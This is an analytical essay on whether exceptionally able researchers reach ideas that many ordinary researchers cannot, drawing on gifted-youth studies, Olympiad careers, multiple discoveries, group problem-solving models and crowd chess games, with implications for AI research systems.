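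Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, report that the level of people's ability predicts how much they achieve, while the pattern of their abilities predicts the field in which they achieve it. Tests of spatial ability improved predictions of whether gifted children would later patent inventions or publish in the humanities. A single overall score could therefore miss a highly talented future engineer.

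These results make it hard to believe that ability stops mattering at 120, or even at 140. They don't show that its effects grow in proportion to its rarity. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1 percent in mathematics into their fifties, and 4.1 percent of them had tenure at a major research university. In the 2021 review, the rates for two groups from the top 1 in 10,000 were 7.5 and 4.3 percent. The comparison is rough, because these two groups were younger and many of their members had qualified on verbal ability. Still, their members were a hundred times rarer, and the tenure rate was less than twice as high in one group and about the same in the other.

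Graduate admissions can also identify future high achievers as well as an early test does. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on a test at 12 with 586 students admitted to leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties the two groups had been about equally successful. Admissions committees could judge interest, persistence and years of university work, which a two-hour exam at 12 does not measure.

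The study also can't fully separate the effects of ability from those of the opportunities that came with high scores. Stanley's project offered summer courses in which children with scores of 500 learned a year's worth of a high-school subject in three weeks, and children with scores of 700 learned at least twice as much. This could be how ability leads to achievement, but it also gave the best scorers a head start by the time they reached university.

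### From the Mathematical Olympiad to the Fields Medal

Mathematics provides a harder test of ability and a rarer kind of achievement. Each year, countries send up to six teenagers to the International Mathematical Olympiad to solve six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

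Each additional point was associated with more success later, and points on the hardest problems predicted it best. The table scales Agarwal and Gaule's estimates to a difference of 11 points, which is one standard deviation among the contestants.

| Later achievement | Share of all contestants | Difference that goes with 11 more points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +11 percentage points |
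| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | +1.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.3 percentage points |

Contestants who scored 11 points higher also published roughly a third more papers. The rarest honours therefore depended on the score more than routine output did, whereas a threshold would predict the opposite. The same pattern appears among people with doctorates in mathematics, where an Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of the ten leading departments. The exact ratio is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants had won the medal.

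Olympiad problems only partly resemble research. Contestants know that each problem has a solution, have a few hours to find it and can't consult anybody, while a research mathematician may spend years deciding which question to ask. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean skill at solving problems as a teenager, whether it comes from innate ability or practice. They also say that a high score might itself help a career, for example by getting someone into a better university.

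The comparison between countries shows that later achievement depends on much besides the score. Contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56 percent fewer citations. They were also about half as likely to earn a doctorate from a leading department. Agarwal and Gaule checked whether they had gone into other academic fields or industry instead, and found no sign of it. Some may have trained harder for the competition or cared less about mathematics as a career, so equal scores need not mean equal promise. But if the gap is mainly due to unequal opportunity, there are already people capable of exceptional research who don't get the chance to do it. Giving them better conditions would be a third option, besides hiring more researchers and finding abler ones.

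### Missed laureates, high earners and famous scientists

The best-known evidence against the value of extreme ability comes from an earlier study of gifted children. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 children in California, mostly with IQs of 135 or more. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he had tested and rejected later won the prize for physics. They were Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who described the eight hurdles.

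Terman's misses show that one childhood score can't rule anybody out. If a test's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, a child whose scores would average 140 over many tests will score below 135 about one time in six. The misses are much weaker evidence that ability doesn't matter, because Nobel Prizes are so rare that almost any group of 1,500 people will probably win none. If one American child in a million went on to win a science prize, and Terman's children were each a hundred times as likely to do so, the expected number of winners among them would be only 0.15, and there would be an 86 percent chance of no winner.

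A more serious challenge comes from Sweden, where young men once had to take a test of cognitive ability for military service. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later success at work. They found that ability and pay rose together over most of the range. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability stayed level at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in rank among prestigious occupations, including professors, were unrelated to ability.

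The Swedish study measures how able successful people are, while the American one measures how successful able people are, and the results can differ. In a hypothetical country, everyone earns €50,000 plus €10,000 for each standard deviation of ability, and one person in a hundred, chosen at random, gets an extra €200,000. The people who earn over €200,000 are there by luck, so their average ability is ordinary, even though each standard deviation still adds €10,000 to anyone's pay.

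Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted the plateau because they expected family background and cumulative advantage to dominate at the top. The University of Amsterdam (2023) adds that the study covers only men in Sweden and measures only cognitive skills. The conscripts' test probably had too few hard questions to separate the most able, but this is unlikely to explain a plateau that starts only one standard deviation above average. The study is good evidence that high pay doesn't imply exceptional ability, but it tells us little about discoveries.

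In a 2017 essay on why he found an intelligence explosion implausible, the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that he saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to make a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. He noted that famous scientists such as Richard Feynman reportedly scored in the 120s, as do many undistinguished scientists, while most people with extraordinary scores never solve a major problem. He concluded that circumstances, rather than intelligence, usually limit what people achieve.

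The rarity of very high IQs weakens the argument from famous scientists. On a bell curve, about 15,000 people have an IQ between 130 and 170 for every one above 170. Even if each person above 170 were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, people in the lower range would still make about fifteen out of sixteen such discoveries. A list of great scientists would therefore include few people above 170 whether extreme ability helped enormously or not at all. It is more useful to compare rates of achievement, which the precocious youth and Olympiad studies both found to be higher among higher scorers.

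Chollet's point about circumstances has better support. He would expect both the gap between equally high-scoring contestants from rich and poor countries and the modest differences in tenure between the top 1 percent and the top 1 in 10,000. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* proposes, as a compromise, that the benefit of more intelligence depends on a person's other traits, so a brilliant but incurious person might gain little from being more intelligent.

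### Better odds and new ideas

All the studies of high achievers measure how likely a person is to succeed, for example by obtaining a patent or winning a medal. None records whether anyone else could have had the same idea. The studies can therefore refute the claim that more ability stops helping at the top, but they don't support the claim that some ideas are beyond any number of ordinary researchers.

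For the Fields Medal, a group's size can make up for a very large gap in individual odds. Agarwal and Gaule's data include 145 International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists with doctorates in mathematics and 9,049 graduates of the ten leading departments. If a gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as one of these graduates, the graduates as a group should win about as many as 181 gold medallists would, which is more than the 145 can expect. Some people belong to both groups, so the true contribution of the other graduates is smaller.

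Fields Medals may also make ability look more important for reaching new ideas than it is. The committee awards at most four every four years, so they go to the best mathematicians of the day, however good their work is. If every Olympiad gold medallist had chosen another career, other people would have won the Fields Medals, perhaps for lesser theorems or for the same theorems a few years later.

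A better test would follow particular open problems, for example after a star scientist dies. It would also use Olympiad scores, which measure ability long before anyone solves the problems.

### Beyond the human range

It seems reasonable to extend the upward trend among gifted people slightly past human ability, to machines. Achievement is still rising with ability at about the highest level anyone has measured, and it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits ended exactly at the limit of human ability. An AI system slightly better than the best mathematicians, with similar strengths, would probably prove somewhat more than they do.

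Studies of gifted people suggest that more ability goes with more success, but they don't establish how much more, or how far the trend continues. Davidson's illustration in the debate over intelligence explosions makes a stronger assumption, that every further standard deviation of researcher productivity speeds up progress by the same factor. The share of people with at least one patent, for example, can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't be used to predict the output of someone who might file ten thousand.

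IQ also has no natural unit. An IQ score is a position in a ranking of people, converted to a bell curve, so it can't be extended beyond the human range the way a tape measure can be used on something taller than any person. An IQ of 200 should occur about once in 76 billion people, so even that score has little practical meaning, and an IQ of 300 has none. Forecasters face the same problem when they express an AI system's research taste in standard deviations of human taste, because a score above the human range only means that the system is better than everybody, not by how much.

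The correlations in human data also come from people with the same basic kind of brain, similar lifespans and about the same speed of thought. In people, ability in one area tends to go with ability in others, so one exam at age 12 can predict a good deal. AI systems can be far more uneven, and the data on gifted children don't show how much a system with such mixed strengths and weaknesses would discover. Comparisons with chimpanzees suggest that a larger change in ability can make entirely new activities possible, but they rely on a single gap between two species.

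Direct comparisons between weaker and stronger AI systems would at least avoid the problem of scale, because the number of attempts a weaker system needs to match a stronger one means the same thing below and above the human range.

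## Whether discoveries depend on who makes them

History sometimes shows whether a discovery needed the particular person who made it. In a multiple discovery, two or more people find the same thing independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day.

A discovery's lead time is how much later it would have come without its finder. Bell's lead time was close to zero. If only ordinary researchers were left to make a discovery, its lead time would be perhaps a few years under the speed claim, centuries under the cost claim, and infinite under the access claim. Even a short lead time can be valuable. A contributor to the online discussion *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* points out that if important discoveries must come in sequence, making one a year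 early brings all the later ones forward by a year.

### The case for inevitability

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

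In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those with only one known finder. Other people may have been close behind and stopped when they heard the news. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton's evidence included how much scientists care about being first, which would make little sense if they had no rivals. Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later rediscovered.

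Merton (1963) still had a place for genius. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he called a genius "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". On this view, a genius makes many discoveries that other people would eventually have made, though no other single person would have made all of them. This is compatible with the speed and cost claims but contradicts the access claim.

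His evidence was that geniuses themselves took part in many multiples. His 1961 paper counted at least 32 that the physicist Lord Kelvin shared with a total of 30 other scientists. But those scientists included Helmholtz and Poincaré, who were not ordinary researchers either. A multiple refutes the access claim only if at least one finder was an ordinary researcher. Many famous multiples don't meet that condition, including the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz and the discovery of a method for studying gaps between prime numbers by James Maynard and Terence Tao, who both won the Fields Medal.

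Merton also saw that lists of multiple discoveries leave out the failures. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many people tried and gave up. Without that number, nobody can say how many scientists of a given ability it takes to make a solution likely.

### Whether the finders found the same thing

The number of multiple discoveries, those made independently by more than one person, depends on how loosely one describes a discovery. Five people can claim "the steamboat", but far fewer can claim any particular working design. One contributor to the discussion of counterfactual discoveries credits the Roman poet Lucretius with survival of the fittest. Lucretius wrote that badly formed creatures had died out because they could not feed or reproduce. He did not explain how the survivors' descendants could gradually become new species, and that explanation made Darwin's theory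 important.

The conservation of energy is a standard example of multiple discovery, with about a dozen claimants in the 1830s and 1840s. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who compared what they had written and decided that it was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". Each had found some of the pieces that other people later assembled into the theory.

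Computer searches for simultaneous discoveries have a similar problem. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports a check of 80 physics papers that looked like simultaneous discoveries. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries, 30 came from the same authors spreading one finding over several papers, and 16 were not simultaneous discoveries at all.

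In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) use a broader test. They group highly cited papers that displaced the same earlier work, on the assumption that such papers solve the same problem. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which they treat as discovered independently by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's measurements before they built their model, so the two discoveries weren't fully independent.

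### What chance alone would produce

Even a long list of genuine multiples is compatible with researchers missing a great deal. Derek de Solla Price, who also studied cumulative advantage, explained why with a thousand blindfolded men who each reach into a tree with a thousand apples and grab one at random. Some apples end up with several hands on them, while others have none. Dean Keith Simonton later applied the same kind of model to lists of multiples. If each available discovery has μ (mu) finders on average, the chance that exactly *k* people find a particular one is

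μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

With an average of one finder per discovery, this gives:

| Number of finders | Share of available discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 6% |
| Four or more | 2% |

So 26 percent of the available discoveries are found by more than one researcher. A historian sees only the 63 percent that somebody has found, and about 42 percent of those were found by more than one. She could reasonably conclude that discoveries don't depend on individuals, even though researchers have missed more than a third of what was available.

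In Price's orchard, every apple is equally easy to pick. Suppose instead that half the ideas are out of everyone's reach and the other half have two finders each on average, so the overall average is still one. Then 57 percent of the ideas remain unfound, and 69 percent of the known discoveries are multiples. Multiples make up a larger share of known discoveries than in Price's orchard because the same effort goes into fewer ideas.

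Real data don't fit the simple model well. Li and colleagues looked at four collections, including Merton's 264 multiples and 1,434 that Simonton had gathered. In all four, a few discoveries had many more finders than the model predicts. We would expect this if ideas differ greatly in difficulty or popularity. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their data can't establish this, because the collections can't include discoveries that nobody made.

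### Why lists of multiples mislead

A list of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) leaves out ideas that only one person reached, so it can't show whether every idea is within ordinary researchers' reach.

A discovery with only one finder usually doesn't show how long others would have taken to make it, because publication usually ends their search. Discoveries that went unnoticed are more informative. Gregor Mendel published his rules of heredity in 1866, and several botanists arrived at them again in 1900, which suggests he was about 34 years ahead.

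New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers duplicate each other's findings. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the scientists were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5 percent of projects would be beaten before they were finished. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, submit their results to a shared database before publication. Two economists used the database to find that 2.9 percent of proteins had independent discoverers. Disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of American patent applications.

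Suppose the person who made a discovery had given up, and the chance of someone else making it was 2 to 3 percent each year. The chance that nobody had made it after twenty years would be 54 to 67 percent, and the average wait would be 33 to 50 years. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, as it might be for an idea that everybody expects to be important, these figures would fall to 12 percent and ten years. Researchers crowd towards promising problems. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one.

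New Things Under the Sun infers that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. These long lead times don't support the claim that smarter researchers reach ideas many ordinary researchers cannot. Most unduplicated papers lack a duplicate because nobody else tried the problem, and plenty of people could have solved an obscure protein's structure if they had wanted to.

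### Four discoveries that came early

*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a question post, asks for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Famous candidates are better than typical papers for testing whether smarter researchers reach ideas that many ordinary researchers cannot, but we often have to guess how much later someone else would have made the same discovery.

Charles Darwin worked out natural selection in private notebooks in 1838 and still hadn't published it in 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea. Wallace had not seen Darwin's drafts, so the twenty-year gap is an unusually direct measure of how much longer the idea would have taken without Darwin. The Scottish landowner Patrick Matthew had published a version in 1831, in a book about timber for warships, but hardly anyone noticed. Wallace left school at about 14 and earned his living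 by collecting specimens. If he counts as an ordinary researcher, natural selection was not an idea that only smarter researchers could reach.

The historian Peter Bowler thinks Darwin mattered more than the comparison with Wallace suggests. According to a contributor to the same discussion, Bowler's book *Darwin Deleted* argues that without Darwin, biologists would have developed other theories of evolution further, and natural selection would have come rather late. Around 1900, many biologists accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection drove it, even though they had Darwin's evidence. The disagreement is partly about whether the discovery counts as made when another person has the idea, as Wallace soon did, or when the whole field adopts it.

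Judging by the dates alone, Albert Einstein seems to have had no lead over other researchers in finding general relativity, his theory of gravity. The mathematician David Hilbert submitted a paper on the same subject on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. But historians disagree about whether Hilbert's paper originally contained those equations. In 1997 Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported that the paper's printer's proofs, from December, lacked them in explicit form. Critics replied that somebody had cut away part of a page of the proofs.

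Whoever is right, Hilbert's work shows how quickly another person could complete the theory, not how soon anyone else would have started it, because he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished version that summer. A contributor to the discussion names only Hilbert and the physicist Gunnar Nordström as having come close, and argues that both were following Einstein's work. Einstein thought special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, had been ripe for discovery in 1905, but the physicist Leopold Infeld recalled that in the 1930s Einstein doubted whether anyone else would have found the general theory by then. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists derived its equations from quantum theory instead. This evidence suggests Einstein was twenty to fifty years ahead, but the later physicists already knew what they were trying to derive.

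The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the best candidate for someone whose ideas nobody else would have had. He taught himself most of his mathematics and filled notebooks with formulas, usually without proofs. Other mathematicians also discovered some of these formulas. The English mathematician L. J. Rogers had published two of the most famous in 1894, and Issai Schur found them independently in 1917. G. H. Hardy, who brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, guessed that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India repeated earlier results. Bruce Berndt, who spent decades proving the formulas in the notebooks, thought this estimate was too high.

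After Ramanujan died in 1920, a bundle of his last formulas disappeared from view, and George Andrews came across it in a Cambridge library in 1976. This is close to an ideal experiment, because for decades nobody could learn the results by reading them. G. N. Watson rediscovered three of the functions in the 1930s, with help from a letter in which Ramanujan described similar ones. Many of the other formulas were still new to mathematicians in 1976. But few people worked on such formulas in those decades, so the long delay may reflect the subject's unpopularity as much as Ramanujan's ability.

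Most modern AI depends on an algorithm called backpropagation. It works backwards from a neural network's output to calculate how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to an error, so that training can correct all of them at once. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, for analysing rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed a version in his doctoral thesis in 1974, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each described one in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

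Researchers still argue about who deserves credit for backpropagation, because calculating the corrections to a network's weights efficiently is a different achievement from showing that a network trained with them learns something useful. But several people were clearly able to find the efficient calculation, including students with no great reputation, such as Linnainmaa, whose version appeared in his master's thesis. The claim that smarter researchers reach ideas that many ordinary researchers cannot therefore looks false for one of the most important ideas in AI. We can't test whether others would have found the transformer independently, because everyone could read about it as soon as Google published it.

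### Greater ability or unusual knowledge

A person can be decades ahead because of greater ability or because of an unusual combination of knowledge. Suppose an idea requires three specialities, each known to one researcher in a hundred. If the specialities are unrelated, only one researcher in a million knows all three, and a field of 10,000 people probably contains nobody who does. The idea could take a very long time to appear even if everyone in the field were equally able. Adding 990,000 researchers would probably help, but so would teaching the other two specialities to someone who already knows one.

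According to a 1990 newspaper report quoted by New Things Under the Sun, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who he thought might know the answer. When contact with the Soviet Union became easier, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people there had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians were as able as Soviet ones, but the two groups had developed different subjects during the decades of Cold War separation.

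Knowledge could also explain much of the agreement between Darwin and Wallace, who had both collected specimens in the tropics and read Thomas Malthus on population. Einstein needed a kind of geometry that few physicists knew, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, guided him to it. Einstein had also spent eight years on a problem that most physicists ignored, so his lead doesn't reflect ability alone. Ramanujan's results are harder to explain by knowledge, because Hardy knew far more mathematics when they first corresponded and was still baffled by some of the formulas in Ramanujan's letter.

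The distinction matters when choosing between better researchers and more of them. If a researcher's lead comes from knowledge, ordinary researchers with varied training may be able to match it, whereas a thousand copies of one AI model all start with the same knowledge. But a group with all the necessary knowledge can still miss the idea if the people who know the separate parts never talk to each other or don't realise the parts belong together.

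## When many people can stand in for one better one

A group can do surprisingly well even if its members never combine their knowledge. Each person tries the problem alone, and the group keeps the best result.

Suppose the quality of ordinary researchers' attempts at a problem follows a bell curve, and reaching a particular idea takes an attempt 6 standard deviations (SDs) above their average. About one ordinary attempt in a billion is that good. If a better researcher's attempts have the same spread but an average 3 SDs higher, about one in 740 reaches the idea. One of her attempts is therefore worth about 1.4 million ordinary ones.

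Ordinary researchers need so many attempts because the share of attempts above a height *x* shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), which falls faster and faster as *x* grows. For one attempt in *n* to get above *x*, *n* has to be about e^(x²/2). Solving for *x* gives:

x ≈ √(2 ln n)

The approximation runs a little high, as the table shows.

| Attempts (n) | Height that one attempt in n exceeds | √(2 ln n) |
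|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 3.1 SDs | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 4.8 SDs | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 SDs | 6.4 |
| 1 trillion | 7.0 SDs | 7.4 |

Every row has a thousand times as many attempts as the row above it, and each thousandfold increase gains less height than the last.

Whether the company does better with a thousand competent copies or four better researchers depends on how many attempts each one makes. If each makes one attempt, the best result of the four typically matches the best of the thousand when the four's average is 2.2 SDs higher. If each makes a thousand attempts, an advantage of 1.2 SDs is enough, because having 250 times as many attempts improves the best result less when both groups have already made many.

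Assuming a bell curve is unfavorable to the case for many ordinary researchers. On the gentler curve from the discussion of gradual limits, every thousandfold increase in attempts improves the best idea by about the same amount.

A wider spread can also make up for a lower average. If the standard deviation of ordinary researchers' attempts were 50% larger, about one in 32,000 would reach the 6-SD idea, instead of one in a billion. But attempts that resemble one another help much less. Suppose half the original variance comes from something everyone shares, such as the same textbooks or, for copies of an AI model, the same training. If that shared part is average, the group needs about 93 quadrillion attempts. The same calculation applies when engineers sample an AI model many times on one problem.

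### Recognising and combining answers

Varied attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Suppose the people sifting a billion attempts wrongly approve one bad idea in a million. They end up with about a thousand false discoveries and one true one, while the better researcher's 740 attempts will almost certainly produce no false discovery. To do better than its best single attempt, a group must also be able to divide the task into parts and combine the finished parts.

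In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there too. Three of the 21 individuals and three of the five groups solved it. Shaw thought the groups did better because their members corrected one another.

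Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, showed that Shaw's groups might have done nearly as well without any useful discussion. If one person in seven can solve the puzzle, a group of four has a 46 percent chance, or 1 − (6/7)⁴, of containing at least one solver. Shaw observed that 60 percent of groups solved it, but with only five groups, the difference could be due to chance. The same calculation matched the results for one of the other puzzles but not for the third, which three groups and no individuals solved.

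The calculation assumes that a group adopts the right answer as soon as one member finds it. This is reasonable for river-crossing puzzles, because anyone can check a solution by running through the moves. If the groups had needed three votes out of four, and people had voted only for answers they had found themselves, the chance of success would have been about 1 percent.

Groups in other experiments were also good at recognising right answers. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* reports two experiments in which people had to infer a rule from evidence. Given more time and evidence, groups did as well as their best members, but very few of the new hypotheses that emerged from group discussion were correct.

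Lorge and Solomon also considered groups that combine partial solutions. Thirteen of Shaw's 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, while none of the groups did. Suppose the puzzle has two stages, and 15 percent of people can do both, 15 percent only the first and 15 percent only the second. A group of four that combines its members' partial solutions would then succeed 61 percent of the time. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match Shaw's results, so the close fit is weak evidence that her groups worked this way.

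The example matters more for the access claim if nobody can do both stages of the puzzle. Suppose 15 percent of people can do the first stage and a different 15 percent can do the second. Nobody working alone will ever solve the puzzle, however many people try. But a group of four that pools its work will solve it about 20 percent of the time, and a group of twenty about 92 percent of the time. The group can reach an answer that no member could reach alone, provided that each stage has at least one member who can do it and no stage needs a concept that none of them can form.

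### Whether diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that variety can be valuable enough for a company to do better by hiring researchers at random than by hiring the best. They summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

Their simulation places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and jumps ahead by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next member of the group takes over from the same point, and the group stops when no member can find a higher value. With step lengths of up to 20, ten solvers picked at random averaged 96.1, while the ten best individual solvers averaged 93.5. The best solvers had similar step lengths, so they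 tended to get stuck in the same places.

However, the solvers differed very little in ability. In one run with step lengths of up to 12, the best solver working alone scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The simulation shows that variety can outweigh a small difference in ability, but it does not include a difference as large as that between a researcher who needs 740 attempts and others who need a billion.

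Hong and Page also proved that, with large enough numbers, a random group of solvers will beat a group of the best. They assumed that no solver always finds the best point alone, that whenever one solver is stuck another can find an improvement, and that one solver is better than all the rest.

Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is wrong as stated, because a solver can leave one point for another that is no better. She also argued that the corrected theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagined six types of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six types, which together never get stuck. But keeping the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws gives fifty copies of the best type, which get stuck wherever one copy does.

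Thompson considered this irrelevant to hiring because job applicants do not come in thousands of identical copies, but AI models used as researchers very nearly do. A company that runs a thousand copies of its highest-scoring model is in a similar position to the person who ends up with fifty copies of one solver, unless it finds a way to make the copies work differently.

Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. They did worse than the typical random group, so she attributed the random groups' success to randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defends the diversity explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and says the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but treats her point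 about randomness as valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

A simpler model avoids groups of clones. In *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), Geller and Misiurewicz give each person a set of skills of varying strength and make a problem harder by letting fewer skills help with it. With twenty skills in total, for example, one pair of people might share the same two skills, each of which works half the time. Another pair might have four different skills between them, two each, and each skill works 40 percent of the time. On the easiest problems, where any skill can help, the stronger pair succeeds 94 percent of the time and the more varied pair 87 percent. On the hardest, where only one skill helps,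 the stronger pair succeeds 7.5 percent of the time and the more varied pair 8 percent. So variety can outweigh ability on hard problems, but in this example the advantage is tiny.

### Two champions against the world

One test with real people was a chess game that Garry Kasparov, widely considered the best player in the world, played over the internet in 1999 against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part. Four experts aged 14 to 19 recommended moves, players discussed them on a bulletin board, and their team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

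Individuals found some of the World team's best moves. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American women's champion, found its tenth move, which nobody had played in a recorded game. She persuaded another adviser to recommend it too, and it won 53 percent of the vote. Eight moves later, the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman found a subtle move at a critical point.

The crowd contributed more by testing ideas. Krush kept a tree of everyone's suggestions and refutations, so people could build on earlier analysis without repeating it. On move 19, players on the bulletin board found a flaw in analysis by a group of Russian grandmasters. Krush's recommendation won every vote from the 10th move to the 50th.

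The testing became unreliable near the end, when only seven pieces remained and the chess programs of the day gave poor advice. On move 54 the adviser Étienne Bacrot recommended a queen move that, as later computer analysis showed, would have held the draw. Krush and others on the bulletin board did not recognise it as the right move and preferred to give up a pawn. The voters followed them, and Kasparov could then force a win.

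Magnus Carlsen played an even larger crowd in 2025. Any member of Chess.com could join, and about 143,000 did (Michigan Public, 2025). The pieces on the back row started in a random order, which made memorised openings much less useful. The crowd forced a draw after six and a half weeks.

*Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by the Chess.com writer TarjeiJS, reports 508,000 votes over 32 moves. That is about 16,000 per move, far fewer than the 143,000 players in the title. On move five, 35 percent of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and a sound alternative beat it by only 700 votes. The World team also had five coaches, including a grandmaster. One of them, Dane Mattson, said the team began looking for moves that might lose it the game and asked how Carlsen could win if it didn't collapse.

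Avoiding losing moves suits a crowd, because one person who sees why a move loses can warn everyone else. Carlsen said the World had played very soundly, though perhaps without "the most enterprising options", and this was enough for a draw. The game is good evidence that a crowd with expert help can avoid mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can find ideas as good as a champion's. Free chess programs have also been stronger than any human for years, so a few players who quietly consulted one could have improved the World's advice.

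Other crowds have lost to top players. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, and Carlsen beat a team open to all of Norway in 2014 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, 2025).

### The gap between primes

A chess team has to agree on a move every day or two, even if nobody has a good idea, while mathematicians can wait until someone has one. A proof is also easier to check than a chess move whose consequences stretch twenty moves ahead.

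Mathematicians have long believed that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by only 2, as 11 and 13 do. Before 2013 nobody could prove the same for any fixed gap, however large. Three specialists came close in 2005, and others then tried to complete their argument. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire in his late fifties, announced a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart.

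Zhang had worked alone and published very little. Judged by his earlier work, he would have counted as ordinary, yet he found what many specialists with far better records had missed. A company hiring only the four mathematicians with the best records would not have hired him, but one hiring a thousand might have. His success is an argument for supporting many people when nobody can tell in advance who will have the idea.

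In June, Terence Tao and other mathematicians began a Polymath project to lower Zhang's bound. Polymath projects, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009, are collaborations in which anyone can contribute to a proof in public on blogs.

Zhang's argument happened to be easy to divide among many people. It slides a pattern of numbers, such as 0, 2 and 6, along the number line. Shifted by 5, this pattern lands on 5, 7 and 11, which are all prime. (Some patterns, such as 0, 2 and 4, can't do this repeatedly because one of their numbers always lands on a multiple of 3.) Zhang proved that any suitable pattern with enough numbers lands on at least two primes infinitely often. Those two primes can't be farther apart than the pattern is wide.

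Some participants could therefore try to prove that fewer numbers were enough, while others used computers to search for the narrowest pattern of each size. Combining their results only required looking up the width of the narrowest pattern found for that many numbers.

| Date | Who lowered the bound | Numbers in the pattern | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
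| July 2013 | Polymath | 632 | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | James Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| April 2014 | Polymath, using Maynard's method | 50 | 246 |

Polymath's first round divided the bound by about 15,000, far more than any other step in the table. This ratio doesn't show that Polymath contributed more than Zhang, because Zhang produced the first finite bound and had no earlier one to divide. The group was extremely good at improving an existing idea. It was also good at checking one, because its members reworked Zhang's argument line by line as they looked for ways to lower the bound.

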